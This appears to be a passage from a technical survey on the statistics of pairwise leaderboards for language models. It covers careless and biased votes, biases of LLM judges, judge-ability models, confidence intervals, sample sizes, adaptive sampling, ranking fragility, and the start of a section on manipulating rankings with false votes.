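The voting rules described so far take the votes as given, but some votes are mistakes. A judge makes a *random error* when the verdict has nothing to do with the two answers, for example when a tired visitor clicks any button to reach the next screen. A *systematic bias* consistently favours one kind of answer, such as the one on the left or the one that most resembles the judge's own. More votes average out the chance variation from random errors, but they don't correct the errors' effect on the scale of the scores or reduce systematic bias.

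### How random votes compress scores

Suppose that a share ε of all votes are coin flips and the rest follow the true win rate *p*. The observed win rate is then

*p*′ = (1 − ε)*p* + ε/2.

If A truly beats B 70% of the time and 20% of votes are cast at random, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 10% = 66% of the votes. This shrinks the gap on the Elo scale from 147 points to 115, and wider gaps shrink by more.

| True win rate | Observed win rate | True gap | Observed gap |
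|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 35 | 28 |
| 70% | 66% | 147 | 115 |
| 90% | 82% | 382 | 263 |
| 99% | 89% | 798 | 367 |

If 20% of votes are coin flips, even a model whose answer is always better gets only 90% of the votes, so the measured Elo gap between two models can't exceed about 382 points.

Collecting more votes makes the result more precise but not more accurate. Suppose a model's true win rate is 70%, but judges' errors lower the measured rate to 66%. After 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 75% and includes the true rate. After 10,000 votes, it runs from about 65% to 67% and excludes it. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges of unequal quality and found that the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model contained the true scores less and less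 often as the number of votes grew.

Compression leaves the order intact if every pair has the same number of votes and the same share of random votes. In the three-model example, the totals of 110, 100 and 90 wins would become 108, 100 and 92, and the gaps between neighbours would fall from 23 points to 19. The order can change if voters are more careless about some models than others. Suppose A truly beats C 75% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If 30% of the votes between A and C are random but only 10% of those between B and C are, A's observed win rate against C is 67.5% and B's is 68%.

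Judges who are equally careless on every pair can also reverse the order of two models when some pairs have no votes. Suppose model A beats a reference model 90% of the time, a gap of 382 points. Model B has never met the reference, but it beats model C 75% of the time, and C beats the reference 74% of the time, which puts B 373 points above the reference. If the judges decide 20% of votes by coin flip, A's lead over the reference shrinks to 263 points and B's to 288, so B, the weaker model, moves ahead of A.

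### How often human judges agree

Arena prompts have no answer key, so researchers can't count mistaken votes directly and instead measure how often judges agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Two judges who picked between two answers by flipping coins would agree half the time.

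Chiang and colleagues had experts repeat a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | Users and expert 2 | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

If every comparison had a right answer and judges made independent mistakes, the Llama 2 figures would mean that the experts were right about 95% of the time and the users about 78%. Users would reach 78% if they voted at random 43% of the time and correctly otherwise. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, but the users wrote the prompts and may have known better than the experts what they wanted. On the GPT-3.5 comparisons, the second expert agreed with the users more often than with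 the other expert.

*VisionArena* (2024) reports similar figures for chatbots that answer questions about images. With ties excluded, users and experts agreed on 72% of comparisons, and experts agreed with one another on 77%. A ranking based on 516 expert labels still had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from users' votes. Individual disagreements largely cancel out when each model's score averages many votes.

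Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could matter by replacing some of the verdicts in 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. They tracked three models. With 5% random votes, none moved more than two places. With 10%, one rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. Movement in both directions suggests chance rather than compression of the ratings. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so a few changed verdicts could move them past close neighbours. The experiment shows that mid-leaderboard ranks can shift easily when models have few votes, but Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless.

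An arena can roughly estimate the share of random votes by planting comparisons in which one answer is off-topic. *RSI Arena* (2026) did this in two rounds of voting, and voters passed 261 of 269 checks. If a random click passes half the time, about 6% of the votes were random. But some of these voters were attending a conference on language models and were probably more attentive than the average visitor to a public site. An off-topic answer is also easy to spot, so passing the check does not show that a voter reads two plausible answers carefully.

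Careful judges can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students and gave them unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect, their agreement ranged from −12 to 27. It was low even when they compared models of clearly different strength. A site therefore can't identify careless voters from isolated disagreements, although it could compare the ranking implied by one user's many votes with other users' rankings. Zhao and colleagues also argue that such votes are not simply noise. If people can't consistently prefer one model's answers, the two models may be about equally good at that kind of question, and the scores should reflect this.

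Judges' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged model versions to study rising standards among users. Greater strictness, like leniency, cancels out when a user compares two answers, but it may raise the share of "both are bad" votes.

### Arena's corrections of May 2026

The votes that Arena collects by interrupting direct chats favour the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Since May 12, 2026, Arena has used the extra variables described earlier to correct for both biases on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

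Judges' preference for the answer on the left does little harm if each model appears equally often on each side. Its main effect is then to shrink the measured gaps between models slightly. For example, a left-hand advantage of 50 Elo points would reduce a measured gap of 147 points to about 144.

The advantage for the earlier model's organisation does not even out in this way, because users choose which model to talk to in a direct chat. Suppose this advantage is also 50 points, and one company's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of the chats while another's wrote them in 5%. The first company's models would gain about 20 points on average in these votes, and the second's about 2.5. By comparison, the two leading models on the text board were seven points apart in November.

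Arena's announcement does not give the size of either bias, and part of the second may be a real preference. Users may have picked a company's model for a direct chat because its models suit them or their task. They would then prefer that company's answers even without the earlier conversation. The added variable can't separate this preference from the effect of the conversation, so the correction removes both.

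### Position bias and self-preference in AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people and can judge the same pair twice, so their position bias is easy to measure. The researcher swaps the two answers and checks whether the judge picks the same answer again or the answer in the same position. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this for three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. The table covers pairs on which the judge did not give a consistent verdict after the swap.

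| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three judges leaned towards the second answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1 mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. The sample is small, but the contrast between the two studies suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task and the wording of the instructions as well as the judge. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reuse a correction estimated in a different setting.

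*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that this may be part of a wider preference for text with low *perplexity*, which is text the judge can easily predict. If so, a judge may also favour models whose writing resembles its own, including other models from the same developer.

Swapping the order of the answers does not reveal self-preference, because each answer keeps its model's style in either position. A judge that rates its own answers highly is not necessarily biased either, since those answers may be better. More generally, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for how it is presented, such as its length. Any correction needs either an assumption about the bias or outside evidence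 such as human votes. In the paper's tests of fifteen judges, the preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so an evaluator has to check each judge separately.

Changing the judge can shift a model's win rate by far more than the published margin of error. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) cites a case from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in which Gemini 2.5's win rate against the baseline was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, with stated margins of 2 and 2.5 percentage points. The difference is about 236 Elo points, and it moved the model from second place to eighth. These results are not enough to tell which judge was closer to human opinion, or whether self-preference caused the difference.

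### Order swapping and judges' probabilities

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage of a position but still leaves win rates compressed toward 50%. Suppose a judge picks the second answer regardless of content on 20% of prompts and prefers A to B on 70% of the rest. Swapping the order turns the 20% into ties. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 66%, the same as if the judge had flipped a coin on those prompts.

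A judge's probabilities contain more information than its verdicts. Language models generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so an evaluator with access to these probabilities can see how strongly a judge favours "A" over "B". In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) average A's probability of winning over the two presentation orders. If that probability is 90% when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, the average is 75%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 79%. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, 79% is the judge's preference without the bias, and 75% is slightly too close to 50%.

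Using a judge's probabilities instead of its plain verdicts does not always improve the ranking. Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models as judges on SummEval and compared the resulting rankings with human scores. For several individual judges, plain verdicts gave better rankings because the probabilities were inconsistent across pairs. When the researchers combined all eight judges, probabilities did better, with an average rank correlation of 0.49 against 0.47 for verdicts.

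Kargi and Salinas found that the main problem with verdicts that record only which answer won is the scale of the resulting scores. Eight AI judges graded pairs of answers by 55 Chatbot Arena models on six criteria. They judged each pair in both orders, and the answer with the better average grade won. Rankings based on these verdicts correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking, but individual scores were off by an average of 46 Elo points. The scores were too spread out, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low.

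They attribute this to verdicts, which don't record how close a contest was. An answer graded 9 against 8 counts as a full win, just like one graded 8 against 2, although people would disagree much more often about the first pair. The judges and human voters picked the same winner only 53% of the time when the grades were close, but 85% of the time when the grades were more than four points apart.

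Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each verdict with a probability,

*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)),

where s is the difference between the average grades. They chose β to fit human votes between models other than the one under evaluation. The values for the eight judges ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as 62% of a win and a four-point lead as 88%. The average error fell from 46 points to 18, while the rankings hardly changed. A developer who wants only an order gains little from this, but one who wants to know how large a lead is gains a lot.

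### Estimating the judges together with the models

An evaluator with several judges can average their votes or try to give the better judges more weight. Several recent methods do the latter by adding an *ability* a(k) for each judge k to the Bradley-Terry model:

*p*(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k)(θ(i) − θ(j)))).

If a judge with an ability of 1 picks a model 60% of the time, a judge with an ability of 2 picks it 69% of the time, and one with an ability of 0.1 picks it 51% of the time. A judge with a negative ability tends to pick the weaker model. The fit estimates abilities and strengths together. The equation for the strengths multiplies each vote's surprise, S − *p*, by the judge's ability, so votes from a judge with an ability near zero have little effect on the strengths.

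The votes alone don't determine the sign or scale of the strengths and abilities. Reversing the sign of every strength and every ability leaves all predicted votes unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an unconstrained fit from five random starting points, and two runs produced one order while three produced the reverse. They solve the problem by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, on the assumption that most people vote responsibly. Xu, Tan and colleagues instead require every ability to be positive.

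On real human votes, am-ELO predicted only slightly better than a fit that treats all voters alike, with a mean squared error of 0.121 compared with 0.123. To have enough data on each person, the researchers used only the 42 voters with at least 50 votes each, who had cast 4,321 of the 33,000 votes in the dataset. The method did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted some voters' verdicts, for example by reversing them. It identified the corrupted voters with an F1 score of about 0.9, but they never made up more than half of the voters in these tests.

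Methods that estimate each judge's ability suit AI judges better than human ones, because one AI judge can cast thousands of votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 early Chatbot Arena models. When all judges had equal weight, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.970 with the human ranking. Using estimated abilities raised the correlation to 0.995, equivalent to swapping only three pairs of neighbouring models. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where humans also ranked it, but its lead over Claude v1 was far smaller than the margin of error.

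In another test, which combined six weak judges with two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. But the correlation was measured against the ranking that the weighted method produced from the full data, which favours that method.

### Who counts as a good judge

Without an answer key, these methods can only reward some form of agreement. am-ELO gives voters high ability estimates when their votes match the overall ranking, which itself depends mostly on high-ability voters. Qian and colleagues' method gives higher estimates to judges whose probabilities fit a single scale. Across eight judges, its ability estimates correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles, and at 0.72 with how well the judge's rankings matched human scores. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of quality among these judges, although a judge that always picks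 the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

Qian and colleagues point out that their method can give extra weight to a consistent minority of judges even when they disagree with the rest. The method does not protect against a bias that most judges share, because the votes look the same whether a consistent majority is right or wrong. Xu, Tan and colleagues also assume that judges make independent errors, and they recommend drawing judges from several model families to reduce shared biases.

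Ability estimates are most dangerous when people disagree for good reasons. In the first section's example, the majorities of three groups of judges form a cycle although nobody makes a mistake. If everyone votes on all three pairs, the best-fitting abilities are strongly positive for the largest group, the 40% who rank the models A, B, C, and negative for everyone else. Because of its assumption about responsible voters, the method treats the largest group's taste as the standard of good judgment. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding voters with negative abilities. A site that excluded them would remove 60% of its voters and report the ranking A, B, C with no sign of conflict.

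Filtering prompts carries a similar risk. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* discards versions of a prompt on which an AI judge's verdicts form too many cycles. This removes erratic verdicts, but it can also remove prompts on which the models have different strengths and no single ranking is right.

A less risky use of ability estimates is to choose which voters or judges to check. An evaluator can mix comparisons with an obvious answer in with the real ones, or compare an AI judge's choices with human votes.

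### Placing new models on the human scale

Evaluators can use human votes on older models to learn how an AI judge differs from people, then use that difference to estimate a new model's score before anyone has voted on it. *DIAL* (2026) first corrects for each judge's estimated position bias, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align several judges with human preferences.

Kargi and Salinas also estimate how far off the result may be, using *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval from a method's past errors. For each of 27 models that have both a human score and an AI-judged score, they divide the difference between the two scores by the standard error of the AI-judged score. The 26th smallest of these ratios becomes the multiplier for new models. A new model's interval is its AI-judged score plus or minus the multiplier times that score's standard error.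 The interval will contain the human score at least 90% of the time, on average over new models, provided that AI judges and people differ over the new models much as they do over the 27.

In tests on the other 28 models, intervals based on the calibrated probabilities contained the human score 92.1% to 96.4% of the time, depending on the judge. Their typical width was 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 for intervals based on plain verdicts. Even 74 points is more than twice the 34 that separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November. The guarantee does not ensure 90% coverage for every kind of model, and it is weakest for a model with a new style or from a new family, which may not resemble the older models.

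Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, model the judges' biases directly. Their method, ANCHOR, sets the log-odds that judge k prefers model i to model j to

a(k)(θ(i) − θ(j)) + b(k, answer i) − b(k, answer j),

where b depends on measurable features of an answer, such as its length and content. Human votes on older models determine their strengths θ. With those known, the judge's verdicts on the same models reveal its ability and its biases. The new model then needs only AI verdicts, as long as the judges treat it as they treated the older ones.

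More AI verdicts improve the estimate only up to a point. If every model's strength doubled and every AI judge's ability halved, the AI verdicts would look the same, so only human votes can determine how wide the gaps between models are on the human scale. In a simulation with 1,000 human votes, increasing the AI verdicts from 1,000 to 16,000 steadily reduced the uncertainty, but a growing share of the remaining uncertainty came from the human votes.

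In simulations that matched ANCHOR's assumptions, its 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on Chatbot Arena data, treating each of 20 models in turn as new and comparing its estimated score with the one from human votes. The typical error was 0.18 on the log-odds scale, or 32 Elo points, compared with 50 Elo points for a simple pooled fit of human and AI votes. ANCHOR's ranks differed from the human ranks by about half a position on average, but its intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models.

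The intervals don't account for error in the human scores, which may explain part of the shortfall. The judges may also have biases that the measured features do not capture. Conformal intervals allow for such unknown biases if they also affected the older models, because the intervals' width depends on the errors that occurred. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the pooled fit's intervals were twice as wide as ANCHOR's and contained the human score for 15 models, only one more than ANCHOR's did.

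## How many comparisons a ranking needs

Even if every judge votes carefully and without bias, the better of two models can receive fewer votes by chance. The smaller the difference between the models, the more votes it takes to rule out chance.

### Two models ten points apart

A model with a 10-point Elo lead wins 51.4% of its votes, or 1.44 percentage points more than an even split. If *n* votes between the two models are independent, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√*n*. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, and it equals the expected lead when

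*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 4,600.

With 4,600 votes, an evaluator has only a 50% chance of ruling out an even split, because the observed lead falls short of its expected value about half the time. An evaluator would probably want a better chance than this. Raising it to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives about 9,500 votes. According to Chiang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day across all its models in early 2024, so this one pair would have needed all the site's votes for five to ten days.

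| Gap in Elo points | Win rate | Votes for the margin of error to equal the gap | Votes for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 98 |

The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes. For the seven-point gap between the two leading models on Arena's text board in November, the figures are about 9,500 and 19,300 votes.

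If 20% of votes are careless and amount to coin flips, a 10-point Elo gap shrinks to 8 points and takes 56% more votes to detect. Ties reduce the number of votes needed if they count as half-wins and the average score stays at 51.4%, because they make the scores vary less. If 20% of votes are ties, the number needed falls by about a fifth.

### What indirect votes add

A leaderboard can also estimate the gap between two models from their votes against other models. Suppose that *M* closely matched models all meet one another, with *n* votes per pair. Any two of them have *n* direct votes, and each of the other *M* − 2 models provides an indirect comparison equivalent to another *n*/2, for a total equivalent to *nM*/2 direct votes. With 20 models, 460 votes per pair therefore estimate each gap as precisely as 4,600 direct votes would. This takes 87,400 votes in total, which is efficient for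 estimating all 190 gaps but far more than the 4,600 direct votes needed for a single gap.

If two models in a large field have *N* votes each, the gap between their ratings is known about as precisely as it would be from *N*/2 votes comparing them directly. The 427 models on Arena's text board have an average of 43,000 votes each. If the votes were evenly spread and the models closely matched, the margin of error on each gap would be under 5 points. The real margins vary widely. The information a vote provides about the gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one model beats the other, so a vote between models 400 points apart provides a third as much information as a vote between equals. A model that has just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes has a margin of about 22 points on its rating, even if its opponents' strengths are known exactly.

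All these figures for indirect votes assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

### Confidence intervals for scores

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by simulation. Given 300 votes, the analyst draws 300 from them at random, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each score form its 95% confidence interval.

A closed-form interval avoids the refitting by adding up the information in the votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a quick version,

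variance of θ(i) ≈ 1 / Σ *n*(i,j) *p*(1 − *p*),

where the sum runs over model i's opponents and *p* is its predicted chance of beating each one. For model A in the three-model example, the sum is 49.4, which gives a standard error of 25 Elo points. This version treats the opponents' strengths as known. The full calculation inverts a matrix that covers all the models at once. It puts A ahead of B by 23 points, with a margin of error of 56. So even without the cycle, 300 votes would be too few to establish that A is better than B. The margin would equal the gap after about 1,700.

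Both formulas assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. Chiang and colleagues instead chose a *sandwich* estimator, which stays valid when it is not:

covariance = J⁻¹ S J⁻¹.

The matrix J contains the same *p*(1 − *p*) terms as before, and S contains the squared differences between the actual results and the predictions. If the model is true, S and J are about equal and the formula reduces to J⁻¹.

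In the three-model example, the sandwich margin is 55 points instead of 56, although the fitted model mispredicts every pairing by almost 17 votes in 100. A sandwich interval measures uncertainty about the score the fit would reach with unlimited votes, whether or not that score describes the pairings well, so it doesn't warn of a bad fit.

When Chiang and colleagues replayed 213,576 Chatbot Arena votes, the bootstrap and sandwich confidence intervals were nearly the same. They chose the sandwich method because its intervals were narrower in large samples. In simulations where the Bradley-Terry model held, their intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models. In their usual form, these methods don't account for one person casting many related votes or for a bias that judges share.

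### From scores to ranks

The interval around a score is a poor guide to rank, partly because its width depends on where the analyst puts zero, a choice that doesn't affect the votes or the gaps between scores. If the three scores in the example must average zero, each has a margin of about 32 points. If A's score is fixed at zero instead, A has no margin, and B and C have margins of 56 points each.

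Two scores can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their intervals overlap. If the scores have independent margins of 5 points each, the margin on their difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. A gap of 8 points is then significant, although the intervals overlap.

A rank also depends on every other model's score, so all the intervals have to contain the true scores at once. With 20 independent 95% intervals, the chance of that is only 36%. Chiang and colleagues therefore computed wider intervals that hold jointly. For 20 models, a joint region of the kind they describe extends each interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score to about 5.5. With 95% probability, ranks based on this region place no model below its true rank. They also published the ordinary intervals because the joint ones are so conservative.

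Arena now gives each model a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread with two ends:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Here is an invented board with four models.

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
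| P | 1,520 | 1,514–1,526 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1,512 | 1,508–1,516 | 2 | 1–3 |
| R | 1,505 | 1,500–1,510 | 3 | 2–3 |
| S | 1,490 | 1,482–1,498 | 4 | 4–4 |

No model's lower limit is above Q's upper limit of 1,516, so Q could be first. P and R both have upper limits above Q's lower limit of 1,508, so Q could also be third. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues described, the site would have shown only each model's best possible rank, giving 1, 1, 2 and 4.

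Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition P and R are tied because each could rank second, even though P's entire score interval lies above R's. Score intervals are better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models, and an interval for the difference between their scores is better still.

### Choosing the next comparison

A site that picks pairs at random spends many votes on questions it has already answered. The original sampling rule of Chiang and colleagues favours pairs whose win rates are still uncertain. If a pair has *n* votes and σ measures how much they vary, the chance of selecting it is proportional to the expected drop in its standard error from one more vote:

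σ/√*n* − σ/√(*n* + 1).

With equal σ, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as a pair with 400.

In simulations using votes drawn from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to real votes, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the table of win rates to a set precision, while the active sampling rule needed 4,400, a saving of 35%. Estimating the models' scores took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the active rule, a saving of only 5%. The rule targets the win rate in each pairing, whereas a score pools a model's results against all its opponents, so a few thinly sampled pairs affect it less. The target precision for the scores was also coarse, at 0.3 on the log-odds scale, or 52 Elo points.

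An analyst can also choose new comparisons specifically to reduce uncertainty in the scores. Oyarhoseini and colleagues started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and ranked possible new votes by how much each would reduce the total uncertainty in the models' scores. Adding the best 25, equal to 0.04% of the data, cut this total by about 1%. The total is the sum of the variances of all the models' scores, so a few votes involving the least-tested models reduce it most.

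Tournament designs save more when a new model joins an established board. Xu and colleagues proposed a binary search called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which refits the newcomer's score after each match and picks a next opponent close to that score. The number of opponents grows with the base-2 logarithm of the size of the board, so a newcomer to a board as large as Arena's would need 9 opponents instead of 427. Each match still covers a whole set of prompts, which suits AI judges better than human visitors. The method finds a newcomer's approximate position with few opponents, but separating the newcomer from a model 10 points away takes as many votes as before.

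Many evaluators care mainly about the top of the list. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this purpose, which uses grades for single answers instead of pairwise votes. Every model first receives a few grades. After that, the chance of testing a model next is inversely proportional to its current rank. With 15 models, the top model gets 30% of the remaining effort and the last model 2%, compared with 6.7% each under equal allocation.

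In simulations on 37 human evaluations of machine translation, with 290,000 grades in all, the method raised the average rank correlation across different budgets from 0.924 with equal allocation to 0.951. A benchmark procedure that could look up the true ranking at each step also scored 0.951. The paper reports this gain in accuracy at a given budget, not the number of grades saved. The method also makes the order of the weaker models less certain, which the correlation mostly misses because it gives most weight to the leading models. The organisers of WMT 2026, an annual translation competition, have already used dynamic sampling for their human evaluation.

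Sampling by rank wastes tests on the leader when no other model is close. A second method from the same paper uses the gaps between models and their uncertainty to pick the model for which one more grade would do most to settle the order. It scored 0.950, so the refinement made no difference in these data.

### The bias from adaptive sampling

Sampling that depends on earlier results can bias the average observed win rate. Suppose a new model is as good as its opponent, and the site collects a second vote only if the model wins the first. Its observed win rate is then 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5% instead of 50%. The average is too low because a model that loses the first vote gets no second vote that could raise its win rate.

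Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by its pair's chance of selection, which also corrects for this. In the example, suppose the site collects a second vote 20% of the time after a loss, counts that vote five times and always divides the total by two. The average is then 50% again.

Zouhar and colleagues measured a related bias caused by question order. When easy questions came first, models that received few grades had answered only easy questions, so their averages were too high. Sampling by rank then scored 0.849, worse than the 0.873 for equal allocation. Estimating each question's difficulty together with each model's quality raised the score to 0.903.

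### Removing a handful of votes

Two studies asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change a ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the most damaging removals. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of removing each vote separately:

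change in the gap ≈ −(S − *p*) × *c*.

Here *S* − *p* is the vote's actual result minus its expected result, as in the Elo update, and *c* measures how strongly a vote in that pairing affects the gap between the two models in question. The method removes the votes with the largest harmful effects and refits the scores. Because of the refit, any change it reports is real, but it can miss a smaller set of votes that matter only in combination.

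Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, first Vicuna 13B and then StripedHyena-Nous 7B. The users had asked how to package Python code and which C++ projects would look good on a student's CV. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

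Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the audit to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many changes it took in each study to replace the model in first place.

| Dataset | Votes | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
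| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two sets of removal counts differ, most of all for WebDev Arena, because both searches are approximate. Each search finds a number of removals that is enough, but fewer might also be enough.

Percentages are a poor measure of fragility, although they make these numbers sound alarming (5 votes are 0.009% of the Chatbot Arena data). If two models have met in 10,000 votes, the leader's advantage is statistically significant when it has at least 1.96 × √10,000, or 196, more wins than its rival. Removing 196 of the leader's wins, 2% of the votes, erases a lead of that size, and so does reversing 98 of them. With a million votes, it takes the removal of 1,960 wins, or 0.2% of the votes. In a large dataset, removing or reversing a carefully chosen small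 fraction of the votes can therefore always overturn a narrow but significant lead.

### Near-ties and deeper fragility

The Chatbot Arena result mostly reflects a near-tie. If a model has 2,000 votes, removing two surprising losses raises its score by less than one Elo point, so the leader's advantage must have been tiny. Any valid confidence interval would show that those votes could not establish which of the two versions of GPT-4 was better. Huang and colleagues' further tests support this explanation. When they took the second-placed model out of the data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes, and when they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

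The audit suggests that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. The size of the lead matters at least as much, and with only six models there are fewer close rivals. The audit's results can't separate these explanations.

Removing comparisons at random changes a ranking much less than removing chosen ones. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing a random 1% of the comparisons each time. The Chatbot Arena leader under human votes kept first place in 77 trials. The leaders of the other eight datasets, which included basketball and tennis results, kept it in all 100.

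To go beyond near-ties, both studies repeated their audits with confidence intervals. Huang and colleagues treated models as sharing first place when their intervals overlapped. On Chatbot Arena, removing 29 votes was then enough to add another model to the first-place group. This result is weaker than it may seem, because some model is likely to be just below the cutoff wherever it falls. On WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone under this rule, and 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total, had to be removed before another model shared it.

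Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models had to finish with its whole interval above the other's. On the Chatbot Arena votes, this took removing 19 votes or reversing 12, while swapping the two models' ranks took removing 2 or reversing 1. The models were ranked 22nd and 23rd, and the researchers chose them because they looked like the easiest pair on the board to separate. Across the datasets, the strict test required 13 times as many changes on average as a swap. The researchers did not run it at first place on any of the arena datasets, so their results don't show that a few votes can turn a clear leader into a clear runner-up.

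The strict test reveals a weakness that intervals miss. The two models' intervals overlapped at first, so a careful reader would have called them tied, but after the removal of 19 votes that reader would have seen a clear winner. An interval measures how much scores would vary if the site drew a new random sample of votes. It does not account for a filter that discards votes of one kind, a few people who vote repeatedly for the same model, or deliberate tampering. By auditing influential votes, a site can at least identify which ones to inspect before it publishes a close result.

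Changing the list of models can affect a ranking more than a few votes can. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its votes, which were 6.2% of the total. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by 10 places. The reported change in rank correlation implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs changed order, so most of these moves were swaps between close neighbours. Ordinary confidence intervals omit this source of variation because they treat the list of models as fixed.

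## How rankings can be manipulated

The audits in the previous section found that a few well-chosen votes can reorder close rivals, and a high rank is valuable to the companies that build the models. Someone who wants to raise a model's rank can cast dishonest votes, steer the prompts towards the model's strengths or enter extra models. These methods work because a Bradley-Terry score is an average over the votes, prompts and opponents that a site has, so changing that mix can change the score.

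### False votes

In the three-model example, B is second with 100 wins and C is last with 90. Adding ten false votes for C over B would bring the two level. Adding 25 false votes for A over B would do the same by lowering B's score to C's, even though none of those votes involve C. If the site reweights the votes so that every pair counts equally, as Arena does, it would take 8 votes for C over B or 50 for A over B. Reweighting therefore makes the indirect votes less effective in this example but doesn't stop them from working.

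A dishonest voter can't choose the pair or see the models' names before voting. On a leaderboard with 129 models, each model appears in about one in 65 comparisons. The simulations below mostly assume that the attacker can recognise models from their answers.

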